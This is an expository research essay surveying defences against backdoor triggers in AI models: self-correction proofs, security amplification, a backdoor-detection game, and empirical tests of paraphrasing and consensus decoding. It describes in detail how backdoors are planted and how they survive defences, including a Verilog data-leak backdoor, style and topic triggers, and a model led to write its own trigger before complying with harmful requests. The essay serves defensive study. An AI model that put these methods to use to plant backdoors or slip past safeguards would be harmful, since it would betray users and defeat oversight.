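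A global defence produces a complete clean model. A local defence takes one input and returns only the answer a clean model would give for it, which can take far fewer resources. Either is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, because the buyer could otherwise replace the suspect one.

The defence requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check on a random sample of correctly labelled cases. The only assumption the buyer has to take on trust is about the true labels, for example that the correct answer depends roughly linearly on the input. The attacker can't influence whether this is true. An assumption about the model would be much riskier, because the attacker built it.

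#### Why the position of the errors matters

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, where results wrap around after n − 1, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random u and has the program calculate x + u, y − u, and then the sum of those two results. If errors are independent, at least one of the three calculations goes wrong about 39% of the time, so a majority vote over many runs gives the right answer.

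The example assumes that errors fall on inputs chosen independently at random, but an attacker would not place them that way. If n is 1,000, there are a million possible additions. An attacker can corrupt the 1,000 whose first number is 123, or 0.1% of the total, for instance by adding one to each result. Every attempt to add 123 to something begins by computing 123 + u, where only the second number is random, so every run goes wrong and voting cannot help.

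In the earlier 37x example, each question was random over all inputs, so the attacker could put the errors anywhere. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues about planted triggers also allow errors anywhere. Their addition program illustrates how to correct accidental faults, and its 15% is not the share of triggers that an agent could survive.

#### A complete clean model

The global defence applies when each input is a list of yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and all lists are equally likely. Every function of such features is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the features. For example, the majority vote of three features is

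½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

This function has four parities, each with a weight of size ½. The defence works when the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights all have at least some minimum size τ, which is ½ in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a function Fourier-heavy.

The defender queries the suspect model with the standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the parities to which it gives a large weight. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the true labels are equally close to the heavy function, none of the model's weights can differ from the heavy function's by more than τ/3. Every real parity then has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and every other parity has at most τ/3, so a cut-off at τ/2 separates them wherever the attacker put the errors. The defender then estimates the weights again from fresh, honestly labelled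 data and discards the suspect model, keeping only the list of parities, which would be the same for any sufficiently accurate model.

When the labels are yes or no, the defence is proved to work if the suspect model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is about 0.17% in the majority example. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so an attacker could choose about 1,820 triggers and the defence would remove all of them.

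The requirement becomes much stricter for more complicated functions. For decision trees that check up to seven of each input's 128 features, τ is 1/64, and the suspect model may be wrong on only about one input in 590,000. Few real models are that accurate. In return, the defence is efficient for a class of functions that, according to a common conjecture, no efficient method can learn from random examples alone.

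#### One answer at a time

The local defence works when the inputs are ordinary numbers, such as measurements, and the correct answer is close to a linear function of them. Simply adding a random amount to such an input does not work, because the input has limits and does not wrap around. Suppose an input must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker chooses x = 0.05. If the defender splits x into u and x − u with a random u, the second part is usually negative, so it is not a valid input to the model. The split works only when u is below 0.05, and then both parts lie between 0 and 0.05. An attacker who corrupts the model's answers on that 5% of the range therefore controls every answer the defender can use.

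Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through x. They prove that a defender can choose them so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over all allowed inputs. The suspect model's answers at both points are therefore probably uncorrupted, and the defender extends the line through them to predict the answer at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of the occasional corrupted answer. The number of queries does not depend on how many measurements an input contains, and the basic method needs no correctly labelled data.

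The disadvantage is lower precision. When an input has many measurements, random points tend to be far from x and close to each other, so a small error in either answer becomes a large one at x. With n measurements, the guaranteed margin of error is 20n times that of the suspect model. If a model predicts house prices from 100 measurements, and the buyer wants every answer within $10,000, the suspect model has to be within $5 on most inputs. The attacker can also choose where the answer falls within the margin. A refined version removes this bias on average, and its error grows a little more slowly than n, but it needs some correctly labelled data and assumes that nobody has tampered with those labels.

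A similar method handles polynomials of degree d in n measurements by querying d + 1 points on the line, but the error grows by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. With degree 3 and 100 measurements, that factor is roughly 700 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that similar growth is unavoidable in a closely related version of the problem.

#### Why no method works for everything

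All three methods depend on the correct answers following a pattern. If a separate coin flip determined the correct answer to each input, the answers to other inputs would give no information about the correct answer to x. The only evidence would be the suspect model's own answer to x, which the attacker may have changed.

Vitaly Feldman proved that if a learner has to cope with every distribution of inputs and labels, choosing which inputs to ask about gives it essentially no advantage over receiving random labelled examples. A defence must also work when the suspect model is completely honest, and in that case the defender is learning the correct answers by asking questions. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from this that a defence that worked for every distribution would take no less work than training a new model, so the buyer would gain nothing from the suspect model.

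The theorem does not rule out defences that work for particular distributions. These results also apply only to defenders who can do no more than query the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether defenders could do more by inspecting its parameters. In their setting, the attacker picks the input and nature picks the correct answers. In the same year, Christiano and three colleagues analysed the reverse game, in which the attacker picks the correct answers and nature picks the input.

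### Why asking about nearby inputs is weaker

Randomised smoothing resembles these methods in taking a majority vote over the model's answers to randomly chosen questions, which are slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that it can protect an honestly trained model against inputs that happen to fool it, but argue that it fails against planted triggers. It relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one it is given, and an attacker who builds the model can make it wrong about all of them.

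The attacker needs to corrupt very few inputs to do this. With 20 yes-or-no features, only 1,351 inputs differ from x in at most three features, which is 0.13% of all inputs. An attacker can corrupt all of them and still deliver a model that is right on 99.87% of inputs. If smoothing changes up to three features, every altered copy gets the attacker's answer, so the vote for that answer is unanimous. By contrast, if the true answer is the majority value of three features, the global defence tolerates about 1,820 corrupted inputs, so it would remove this trigger completely.

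Self-correction spreads its queries over all possible inputs, so an attacker would have to corrupt a substantial share of those inputs to defeat it, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage. Smoothing uses only queries near x, and these may be such a small share of all inputs that no ordinary test would detect the corruption there.

Real planted triggers are not always this robust. The model that Souly and colleagues trained to switch to German did not switch when a phrase merely resembled its trigger, so a small change to the input would probably have stopped the trigger from working. Smoothing may therefore stop attackers who didn't prepare for it, but it isn't guaranteed to stop those who did.

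### How far is this from language?

Nobody knows a random self-reduction for understanding a message. To use one to answer a question about "Anna is not playing solitaire", a defender would need to turn the message into several others, each of which looks random and reveals nothing about Anna, and then calculate the answer from the replies. With numbers, a defender can hide x by adding r and subtract f(r) afterwards, but there is no known way to add a random sentence to a message and later subtract its meaning from the reply.

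Rewording is a poor substitute because every version has to mean much the same as the original. For example, "Anna isn't busy with a card game" is still about Anna and a card game. In this respect, rewording resembles smoothing over a neighbourhood defined by meaning. An attacker could corrupt the whole neighbourhood by planting a trigger that responds to meaning, although rewording might disable a trigger that depends on the exact words.

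Meta-execution is somewhat closer to self-correction, since a question about the word "solitaire" could come from many different messages, but the question still depends on the message. Suppose one ordinary question in 100,000 concerns that word. A random self-reduction with two questions would keep the chance of asking about it at or below 2 in 100,000, whatever the attacker sent. In meta-execution, an attacker who includes the word makes that question certain. For longer triggers, Christiano hoped that no copy would put the words together again, but he had no proof of this, whereas Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld could prove that their questions were random.

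The other assumptions are also hard to meet. The proofs for planted triggers assume that all allowed inputs are equally likely, but most random strings of words are not messages anyone would send. The proofs also require the correct answers to follow a simple, known kind of function, and no one has a formula that relates the right reply to one email to the right replies to others.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether broader classes of real data have structure that a defender could use. Their proofs do show that a defender can remove a trigger without knowing what it is, even when the attacker chose both the trigger and the input. For language, defenders still lack a way to ask about a message using questions that do not resemble it.

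## What happens when the trigger is a common phrase?

Since nobody knows how to disguise questions about language, Christiano's defence depends on the trigger being rare in the text that the copies read and write. If an agent fails whenever it sees or thinks the phrase "one more", he conceded, "we probably can't really help it". He thought it fair to give up on such an agent, because security amplification can at best make a fairly secure agent more secure, and an agent that fails on many random inputs is not secure enough to start with.

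### How often common phrases appear

The phrase "rest of the" occurs 19,965 times in the more than 385 million words of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), or roughly once per 20,000 words. If "one more" is equally common, and the copies read and write 50,000 words in a run, it appears 2.5 times per run on average. If its appearances are independent, the probability that a run doesn't contain it is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so 92% of runs contain the trigger. Because this is above one half, a majority vote among three runs fails more often than a single run does, 98% of the time.

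A phrase that occurs once per 10 billion words would appear in about 5 of every million runs. The last column of the table below gives the amount of ordinary text that testers need for a 95% chance of encountering the phrase.

| How often the phrase occurs | Chance that a run contains it | Chance that a vote of three fails | Text needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 20,000 words | 92% | 98% | 60,000 words |
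| Once per 72,000 words | 50% | 50% | 216,000 words |
| Once per million words | 4.9% | 0.69% | 3 million words |
| Once per 100 million words | 0.05% | 1 in 1.3 million | 300 million words |
| Once per 10 billion words | 0.0005% | 1 in 13 billion | 30 billion words |

Voting at every step may not protect the agent that fails on "one more", because a common phrase fits many situations and all the copies may write it at the same step. When a user asks how many boxes are left to pack, for example, all three copies may well write "one more". If the copies vote after every 100 words, each copy has only a 0.5% chance of writing the phrase at a given step. The chance of a failure over the whole run would then be below 4% if the phrase appeared in each copy's text independently. But if just one in ten appearances is shared by all the copies, at least 22% of runs still fail, however many copies vote.

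### What testing can find

A trigger this common is at least easy to discover. Sixty thousand words is about the length of a short novel, and if an agent failed every few dozen pages, its developers would notice before releasing it.

If an agent fails in a fraction f of its runs, the probability that n test runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−fn). This probability falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so after n runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 such runs, the limit is 0.03%, and an agent that then handles a million tasks could still fail on 300 of them.

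The rule applies only if testers recognise failures and the tests resemble real use, including in length. Suppose an agent fails when a text contains three particular phrases, each as common as "rest of the". A 1,000-word message has about a 1 in 8,600 chance of containing all three, but a 50,000-word document has a 77% chance. Testers could run thousands of short messages without a failure and still learn little about how the agent handles long documents.

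Even much rarer failures matter because large-scale use can make them certain to happen eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs. At that failure rate, an agent that runs a billion times a day would fail at least once on 63% of days.

The paper estimates such probabilities by breaking a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened. A modest sample is enough to measure the chance of each stage. But the method requires a score for how close the model has come to the event, so testers must know which bad output they are looking for.

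Testers can also go through a list of phrases instead of waiting for them to turn up. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from about a trillion words of public web pages, covering all 1.18 billion five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times. A five-word trigger that occurs once per 10 billion words would appear about 100 times in those pages, so it should be on the list. Trying every entry once would take about 380 times as many model calls as MAKER's million-step run, which a large company could afford, at least with a small model. The search would still miss triggers that work only in a certain context and phrases that people hardly ever write, which someone planting a trigger would probably choose.

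### Rare phrases that an attacker can make likely

The hardest triggers to deal with are too rare for testers to come across but easy for an attacker to bring about by steering the topic. "Not playing solitaire" could be one of them. If one word in ten million of ordinary text belonged to a discussion about giving up solitaire, and the phrase occurred once per 1,000 words in those discussions and nowhere else, it would occur once per 10 billion words of ordinary text. Testers would need 30 billion words to have a good chance of finding it.

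An attacker who knows the trigger phrase can try to make the agent write it by asking for a guide to giving up solitaire, without using the phrase in the request. The phrase has just over a 50% chance of appearing by the time the copies have written 700 words, and a 95% chance by 3,000 words. It appears in only 5 in a million ordinary runs, so its frequency there gives almost no indication of how likely an attacker is to induce it.

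Choosing the topic makes the phrase ten million times as likely at any one place, which takes about 23 bits of influence by Christiano's measure. In a run of 50,000 words, 17 bits would be enough to give the phrase an even chance of appearing. Any user of a general-purpose agent can exert 17 bits of influence by choosing one topic from about 130,000 equally common ones. The defender therefore cannot keep the attacker's influence below 17 bits without also restricting what ordinary users may ask about.

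If the trigger is a common phrase, the copies must vary their wording randomly enough to make that exact phrase rare. Suppose they express the idea once per 1,000 words, and a program picks evenly among ten wordings for each of the idea's three parts. That gives 1,000 possible wordings, so the exact phrase appears once per million words. A 50,000-word run then contains it 4.9% of the time, and a vote of three fails 0.69% of the time. With only 100 possible wordings, the run would contain the trigger 39% of the time and the vote would fail 34% of the time, so voting would hardly help.

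Testers could also cover topics systematically, but 3,000 words on each of ten million topics comes to the same 30 billion words. Choosing tests deliberately would help more. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano guessed that a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random questions. At the upper end of that range, 30 million words would be enough. But the attacker is also selecting topics, and may already know which one to choose.

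### A game of recognising triggers

A defender might instead try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to study when this is possible. The results show that detection depends heavily on how rare the trigger is and who chooses it. They do not directly show whether random wording works, because the defender in the game only detects triggers and does not make an agent behave randomly.

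The game uses functions that answer yes or no to each input, all from a class that both players know. It has four steps:

1. The attacker decides how likely each input is and picks an original function.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger, according to those probabilities.
3. The attacker picks an altered function, which must give a different answer from the original on the trigger but may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
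4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can inspect the function in full and run it on other inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

#### Why chance picks the trigger

If the attacker could pick the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the attacker would find two functions that agree on most inputs and choose an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender couldn't tell which one had the backdoor.

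Suppose each lock in a class opens for exactly one code. The attacker takes a lock that opens for 4821, changes it to open for 7350 instead, and names 4821 as the trigger. The defender sees a lock and a code that doesn't open it, but would usually see the same thing if given an unaltered lock and a random code.

If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original lock, it almost certainly doesn't open that lock. The altered lock must then open for the trigger. A random code almost never opens a lock, so the defender can reject any code that does.

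#### How rare the alteration must be

The main theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number d such that, for some set of d inputs, the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The class of locks has a VC dimension of 1, because any single code opens some locks and not others, but no lock opens with two different codes.

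Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender's lowest possible chance of losing is proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of 50%, which the defender can achieve by guessing.

A flexible class of functions is harder to defend because an altered function can look normal. The attacker can arrange for nearly all inputs to come from a set of d inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers, then change the answer to one of them. The altered function then gives a different answer on about 1/d of the inputs but still belongs to the class.

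If ε is much smaller than that, the defender can win by learning and voting. Suppose d is 10 and the attacker has altered one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its answer on the input being checked. The chance that the sample contains an altered input is at most 20%. If it contains none, all the sampled answers match the original function's, and the learning method in the proof is wrong on at most one input in 20,000 on average. The defender repeats this a few thousand times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. By the bound in the proof, the defender loses about 0.015% of the time.

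Like Christiano's 2016 defence, this method combines randomness with voting, but the randomness is in the choice of training examples instead of the wording.

This condition is very hard to meet for language models. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters the altered share would have to be far below one in 7 billion. A phrase that occurs once per 10 billion words appears in about one in 10 million 1,000-word messages. That is 700 times more often than one in 7 billion, yet testers would need 30 million such messages to find the phrase reliably. However, the theorem allows for the worst possible attacker and class of inputs, and ARC notes that neural networks learn much better in practice than VC dimension would suggest, which would also help a defence based on learning.

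The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limitation, because a real attacker chooses which input to send. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs, and finds that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension. The attacker in that game has less control in other ways, so the result does not simply extend Christiano and colleagues' theorem to chosen triggers.

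#### When the defender has limited time

The method in the proof takes exponential time, but if a class of functions is easy to learn, an efficient learning method can replace it and make the defence practical. Defence can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no checks on the input.

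The defender counts the checks each input goes through in the tree. If a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more checks, because each further check halves the share of inputs that get that far. An alteration that affects very few inputs has to be deep in the tree. If it affects fewer than one in a trillion inputs, a trigger that went through fewer than 20 checks in the original tree must go through more than 20 in the altered one. The defender can therefore reject any input that goes through 20 or more checks, without running the tree on any other input.

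This defence relies on how a function reaches its answer rather than on its answers to other inputs, and it may be hard to extend to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose answer is altered on a single input, written so that no part of the formula receives an unusual combination of values on that input. A defender who checked only individual parts for unusual activity would miss the trigger.

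Christiano and colleagues proved that if two standard cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Their attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. After a trigger is picked at random, the attacker changes the key so that it still gives the right answer to every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer to the trigger. The attacker then writes the opposite of the right answer into the program and scrambles the code so that no efficient method can detect the change. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing even though just one input has a different answer, so a trigger's rarity is not enough to make it detectable.

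Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a function this precise, and the proof applies only to an attacker who writes the function directly. An attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples can't do this. Against such an attacker, the defender still needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko tested whether an existing trigger-search program could supply them. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information about the trigger. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The program had access to the model's parameters and was given the bad response that the attacker wanted.

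### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger defined by its meaning has much the same effect as a common phrase, because it still works when reworded and so turns up in nearly every run. Nobody has to plant it, since an agent may have a natural weakness for a certain argument, however it is worded.

Christiano discussed two examples, an "unreasonably compelling argument" and an appeal to a broken intuition. His general remedy was to have the copies judge an argument in small, abstract pieces, but an argument can't be broken down indefinitely. A person may be able to answer some questions within twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. Most of these intuitive answers may be sound, while a few are badly wrong. For example, someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could construct a problem whose most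 important step relies on such a reaction.

One of his remedies was to ask about random variants of the question, with many details changed. If 30% of the variants still cause the bad reaction, a vote among eleven of them goes wrong about 8% of the time. If 90% do, the vote almost always goes wrong. So variation can remove a weakness that depends on the details, but not one that lies in the intuition itself. The copies could also compare their reactions to similar questions, or examine a question abstractly for reasons to distrust the reaction before any copy has it.

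Christiano also suggested treating a strong reaction as evidence, but not as conclusive. Suppose the group thinks there is a 10% chance that some action is extraordinarily important, and a thought experiment then produces a strong feeling that it is. If that feeling is three times as likely when the action really is important, the probability should rise to 25%. That may justify looking into the action, but not dropping everything else. However, an attacker who searches many thought experiments for one that produces the feeling can produce it whether or not the action is important, and then the feeling is not evidence. To discount it correctly, the group would need some idea of how hard the attacker had searched.

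Christiano proposed a test of whether a judge was right to be convinced by a compelling argument. The judge made a mistake if, with a full understanding of how the evaluation worked, they would not think the argument should have persuaded them. Other copies of the judge can apply this test to an abstract record of the judge's steps. If a single step was wrong, the group can split it further. If the steps were sound but the judge drew the wrong conclusion from them, another copy has to review the overall reasoning, and that review may also need to be reviewed.

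Christiano himself objected to the scheme because an argument might convince every reviewer in turn, however many there were. He doubted that such an argument should count as an attack, but that doubt is justified only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching a bad argument, only about one in a thousand gets through ten reviews, so surviving all ten is strong evidence that an argument is sound. But the reviewers are copies of the same agent. If half of all bad arguments exploit a blind spot that every copy shares, at least half get through no matter how many reviews there are.

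## Does rewording disarm triggers planted in language models?

Researchers have often tested whether rewording removes planted triggers, many of which depend at least partly on exact words. Rewording cannot fix a flaw in how an agent responds to a meaning. In these tests, researchers train a model on data that includes poisoned examples, put the trigger into test inputs, and change each input before the model reads it. Some ask another language model for a paraphrase. Others delete words, make random edits, or use back-translation (translating the text into another language and back). The researchers then measure how often the planted behaviour still appears, known as the attack success rate, and how much worse the model does its ordinary work.

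According to *Probe before You Talk* (2025), paraphrasing as a defence assumes that rewording preserves the meaning of a normal request but destroys a trigger. The paper criticises this assumption for lacking generality. Whether it holds depends on the kind of trigger.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, compared several kinds of trigger. They trained three 7-billion-parameter code models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and poisoned 5% of the training examples. The planted behaviour was to add two lines that copy the circuit's input into a hidden register, from which an attacker could later extract it. The circuit still passes every functional test, and nobody can patch a chip once it is manufactured.

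The triggers were the meaningless token "cf", inserted three times; the sentence "Make sure the code is correct."; and the word "security", placed before "Verilog module". The two test sets were VerilogEval (156 problems) and ResBench (56), which made 18 combinations of model, trigger and test set. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average on VerilogEval and 93% on ResBench. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the average success rate rose from 46% with 1% of the examples poisoned to 97% with 10%.

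GPT-5 reworded the prompts, either by translating them into Chinese and back or by paraphrasing them. For paraphrasing, its instructions were to assume that the prompt was unsafe and make it safe, which encourages it to drop anything odd and probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The table shows attack success on VerilogEval, averaged over the three models. The last column is the team's own defence.

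| Trigger | No defence | Back-translation | Deleting five words | Paraphrasing | Consensus decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", three times | 90% | 51% | 36% | 12% | 5% |
| "Make sure the code is correct." | 89% | 68% | 65% | 10% | 0.6% |
| "security" | 88% | 86% | 79% | 49% | 0.8% |

### Rare tokens

Paraphrasing reduced the success rate of a trigger like "cf" to 12% on VerilogEval and 2% on ResBench. Back-translation left it at 51% and 33%, even though such a token adds nothing to the request and so should be the easiest trigger to remove. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-5 may copy the token into the new text, as a careful translator would with a string that could be a name or an abbreviation.

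The deletion method, ONION, removes the words that make a text hardest for a small language model to predict. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, tested it on BERT, an older model that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. ONION reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 96% to 19%. Three copies of "cf" in a long Verilog request are harder to remove. Deleting one word left the attack's success rate at 89%, and deleting five left it at 36%.

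Paraphrasing barely weakened another rare-token trigger. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, planted an emoji trigger in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in a row of blanks over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Their attacker controlled the training procedure as well as the data, and the trigger worked every time. After Qwen2.5-72B paraphrased the questions, it still worked 94.9% of the time, while the share of answers that a judging model rated at least 4 out of 5 fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. In the paper's example, the paraphrase keeps the emoji.

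Cao and colleagues also deleted a random 5% to 20% of each prompt. When they deleted less than 10%, the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect, since a one-token trigger remains nine times out of ten when a tenth of the tokens are deleted. When they deleted 10% or more, fewer than 60% of the poisoned model's answers were good enough to pass. Repeating the deletion and taking a vote would help only if each round removed more than half of the prompt, which would leave little of the question.

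### Whole sentences

The trigger "Make sure the code is correct." is a reasonable request, so a faithful translation keeps it. For CodeLlama on ResBench, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with or without back-translation. Paraphrasing reduced this trigger's average success rate to 10% on VerilogEval and 2% on ResBench, probably because the sentence adds no requirement and a paraphrase can leave it out.

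Deleting individual words is much less effective. When Kim and Lee filtered the input with ONION, their trigger sentence about a 3D movie still made Llama2-7B abusive 81% of the time, compared with 96% without the filter. *BadLLM-TG* suggests this is because part of a trigger sentence can be enough to set off the model. A rewording that keeps half the sentence may therefore fail too.

Rewording should disarm a trigger more easily if the trigger has several separate parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads its trigger over different parts of a prompt and works only when every part is present. The attacker does this to avoid accidental activations, but it also means that changing any one part disarms the trigger. If a paraphrase kept each of three parts half the time, independently, the whole trigger would survive one time in eight.

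### Ordinary words

The word "security" is harder to remove because security is a plausible thing to want in a circuit and the word has close synonyms. GPT-5 may reword it as "secure" or "safe", and some of the code models react to those words as well. Language models represent words of similar meaning in similar ways, so a link learned for one word partly carries over to the others. The model is unlikely to learn to treat "secure" and "safe" differently from "security" unless its training data also contains enough harmless examples with those two words.

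The link carries over much more in some models than in others. After paraphrasing, the "security" trigger still worked on ResBench 14% of the time for CodeLlama, 32% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Deleting five words stopped the trigger completely on ResBench, where the requests are short, but it still worked 79% of the time on VerilogEval. Deletion also lowered the share of VerilogEval problems the models solved by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with clean models.

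#### Comparing two versions of the request

Consensus decoding, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, doesn't try to find the trigger. A small model first reduces the request to what the circuit must do, so "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once after reading the full request and once after reading the short version. The program combines the scores:

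combined = short + w × (full − short), where w = e^(−1.5D)

D measures how much the two sets of scores differ across the vocabulary. When they nearly agree, w is close to 1 and the program takes the full request into account. When they differ a lot, as they do if the full request contains a trigger, the program relies mostly on the short version.

This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.2% on VerilogEval and 1.4% on ResBench. The rate was zero in 11 of the 18 combinations. The paper reports that paraphrasing achieved a rate of zero in two combinations, but its results table shows only one. The models also solved slightly more problems than clean models without the defence, perhaps because the short requests were clearer.

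Yang and colleagues argue that no trigger can get around this by raising the bad output's score further, but their argument assumes that D, an average over the whole vocabulary, equals Δ, the increase in that one score. Under that assumption, the increase that remains is Δe^(−1.5Δ), which never exceeds about 0.25. With 32,000 tokens, however, a trigger that raised a single token's score by 10 would make D only about 0.06, and 92% of the increase would remain. The triggers in the tests evidently changed many scores at once, and the bound doesn't cover a trigger that changes only a few.

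The method also relies on the trigger being in the part of the request that doesn't affect what the circuit does. An attacker could instead use a trigger that looks like a real requirement, such as special handling for one unusual input value. To test the effect of removing the written description entirely, the team gave Qwen2.5-Coder only the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. No attack succeeded, but the share of problems solved fell from 46% to 17%, because different circuits, for example an adder and a multiplier, can have identical inputs and outputs.

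### Syntax and style

Some triggers are a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a particular word. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two that researchers often use. One is a sentence template that begins with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when". The other is the style of the Bible or of poetry.

Deleting unusual words hardly affects Bible-style or template triggers. In the film-review test in *BadLLM-TG*, the Bible style worked 70% of the time before deletion and 71% after it, while the template stayed at about 95%. Kim and Lee found that deletion helped slightly against the template on Llama2-7B, reducing its success rate from 96% to 87%.

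Paraphrasing should do better because it can rebuild the whole sentence, but an attacker can choose a style that a good paraphrase preserves. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses emotional tone as the trigger, which worked every time on all seven models tested once 5% of the training examples were poisoned. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) recommends styles without obvious formal features, and its six examples include informal and legal writing. A rewriter that keeps the tone of a legal letter also keeps that trigger. But people often write in these styles, so a lawyer could set off the legal trigger several times a day, which makes it easier to discover.

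A rewriter can add the trigger itself. In one attack that Kim and Lee tested, GPT-4o rewrote each poisoned instruction, and the resulting style was the trigger. They did not test paraphrasing as a defence, but a defender who passed every message through GPT-4o would probably set off this backdoor for users who had written nothing unusual. Picking at random from several rewriting models would be a sensible precaution.

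### Topics and dates

Rewording cannot disarm a trigger that is a topic unless it changes the question. *Lethe* describes an attack called virtual prompt injection, which ties a hidden instruction to a subject such as Joe Biden. Whenever a request concerns Biden, the model acts as though the request included that instruction. A paraphrase that keeps the request's meaning still concerns Biden, so it still activates the trigger.

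*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested reworded triggers on a Qwen 2.5 14B model trained to give misaligned answers after an instruction related to ducks. The original wording produced such answers 17.5% of the time, and the phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. The effect generally weakened as a phrase moved further from the original meaning, but it persisted when only the words changed.

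Attackers can deliberately train triggers to survive rewording. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) backdoors an image generator using many paraphrases of one scene, all with the same subject, action, object and setting. The attack targets their shared meaning, so rewording a prompt only produces another version of the trigger.

A date poses the same problem. If an agent fails whenever a request mentions a certain year, a paraphrase can express the year differently, but changing the year itself risks a wrong answer. A program could replace the year with a label and restore it later, as it might with a name or a password. That would work if the agent only had to copy an invoice date into a form, but not if it had to work out whether the invoice was overdue.

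### Triggers that the model writes itself

In all of these tests, the trigger is in the input. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write it. The attacker first asks a harmless question, perhaps about a volcano or a bank account, that leads the model to use the trigger word "dormant". The answer stays in the conversation, so when the attacker then makes a harmful request, the model complies, although the attacker has never typed the trigger.

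This is the closest test so far of an agent that triggers its own failure. It is milder than Christiano's case because the model has to write the trigger word, not just think of it.

The team fine-tuned four models on 1,000 conversations each. In 5% to 20% of these, the first answer contained "dormant" and was followed by a harmful request and a compliant reply. An equal number had almost the same first answer without the word, then a harmful request and a refusal. In testing, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests after writing "dormant". When a question did not lead them to write the word, they refused 83% to 100% of the time, so the behaviour depended on it.

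The next table shows the effect of back-translation through German on the models with the smallest dose of poison, 5%.

| Model | Wrote the word | Complied after writing it | Wrote the word, with back-translation | Complied after writing it, with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 94% | 62% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 100% | 39% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 22% | 100% | 26% | 96% |
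| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 84% | 31% | 71% |

Across all doses, compliance after back-translation ranged from 71% to 100% of the conversations in which the trigger word appeared. For Llama-2 in the table, the trigger appeared and worked in about 56% of all conversations without the defence and 47% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe translating the input but do not mention translating the model's earlier answers. If they did not translate those answers, the defence never changed the text that contained the trigger.

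The experiment also shows that a word that is rare in ordinary conversation can become very likely after the right question. In three large collections of conversations, between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 exchanges contain "dormant". Five hand-picked questions, each asked 40 times, produced it every time in every poisoned model. By Christiano's measure, an increase of that size takes only about 9 to 12 bits of influence.

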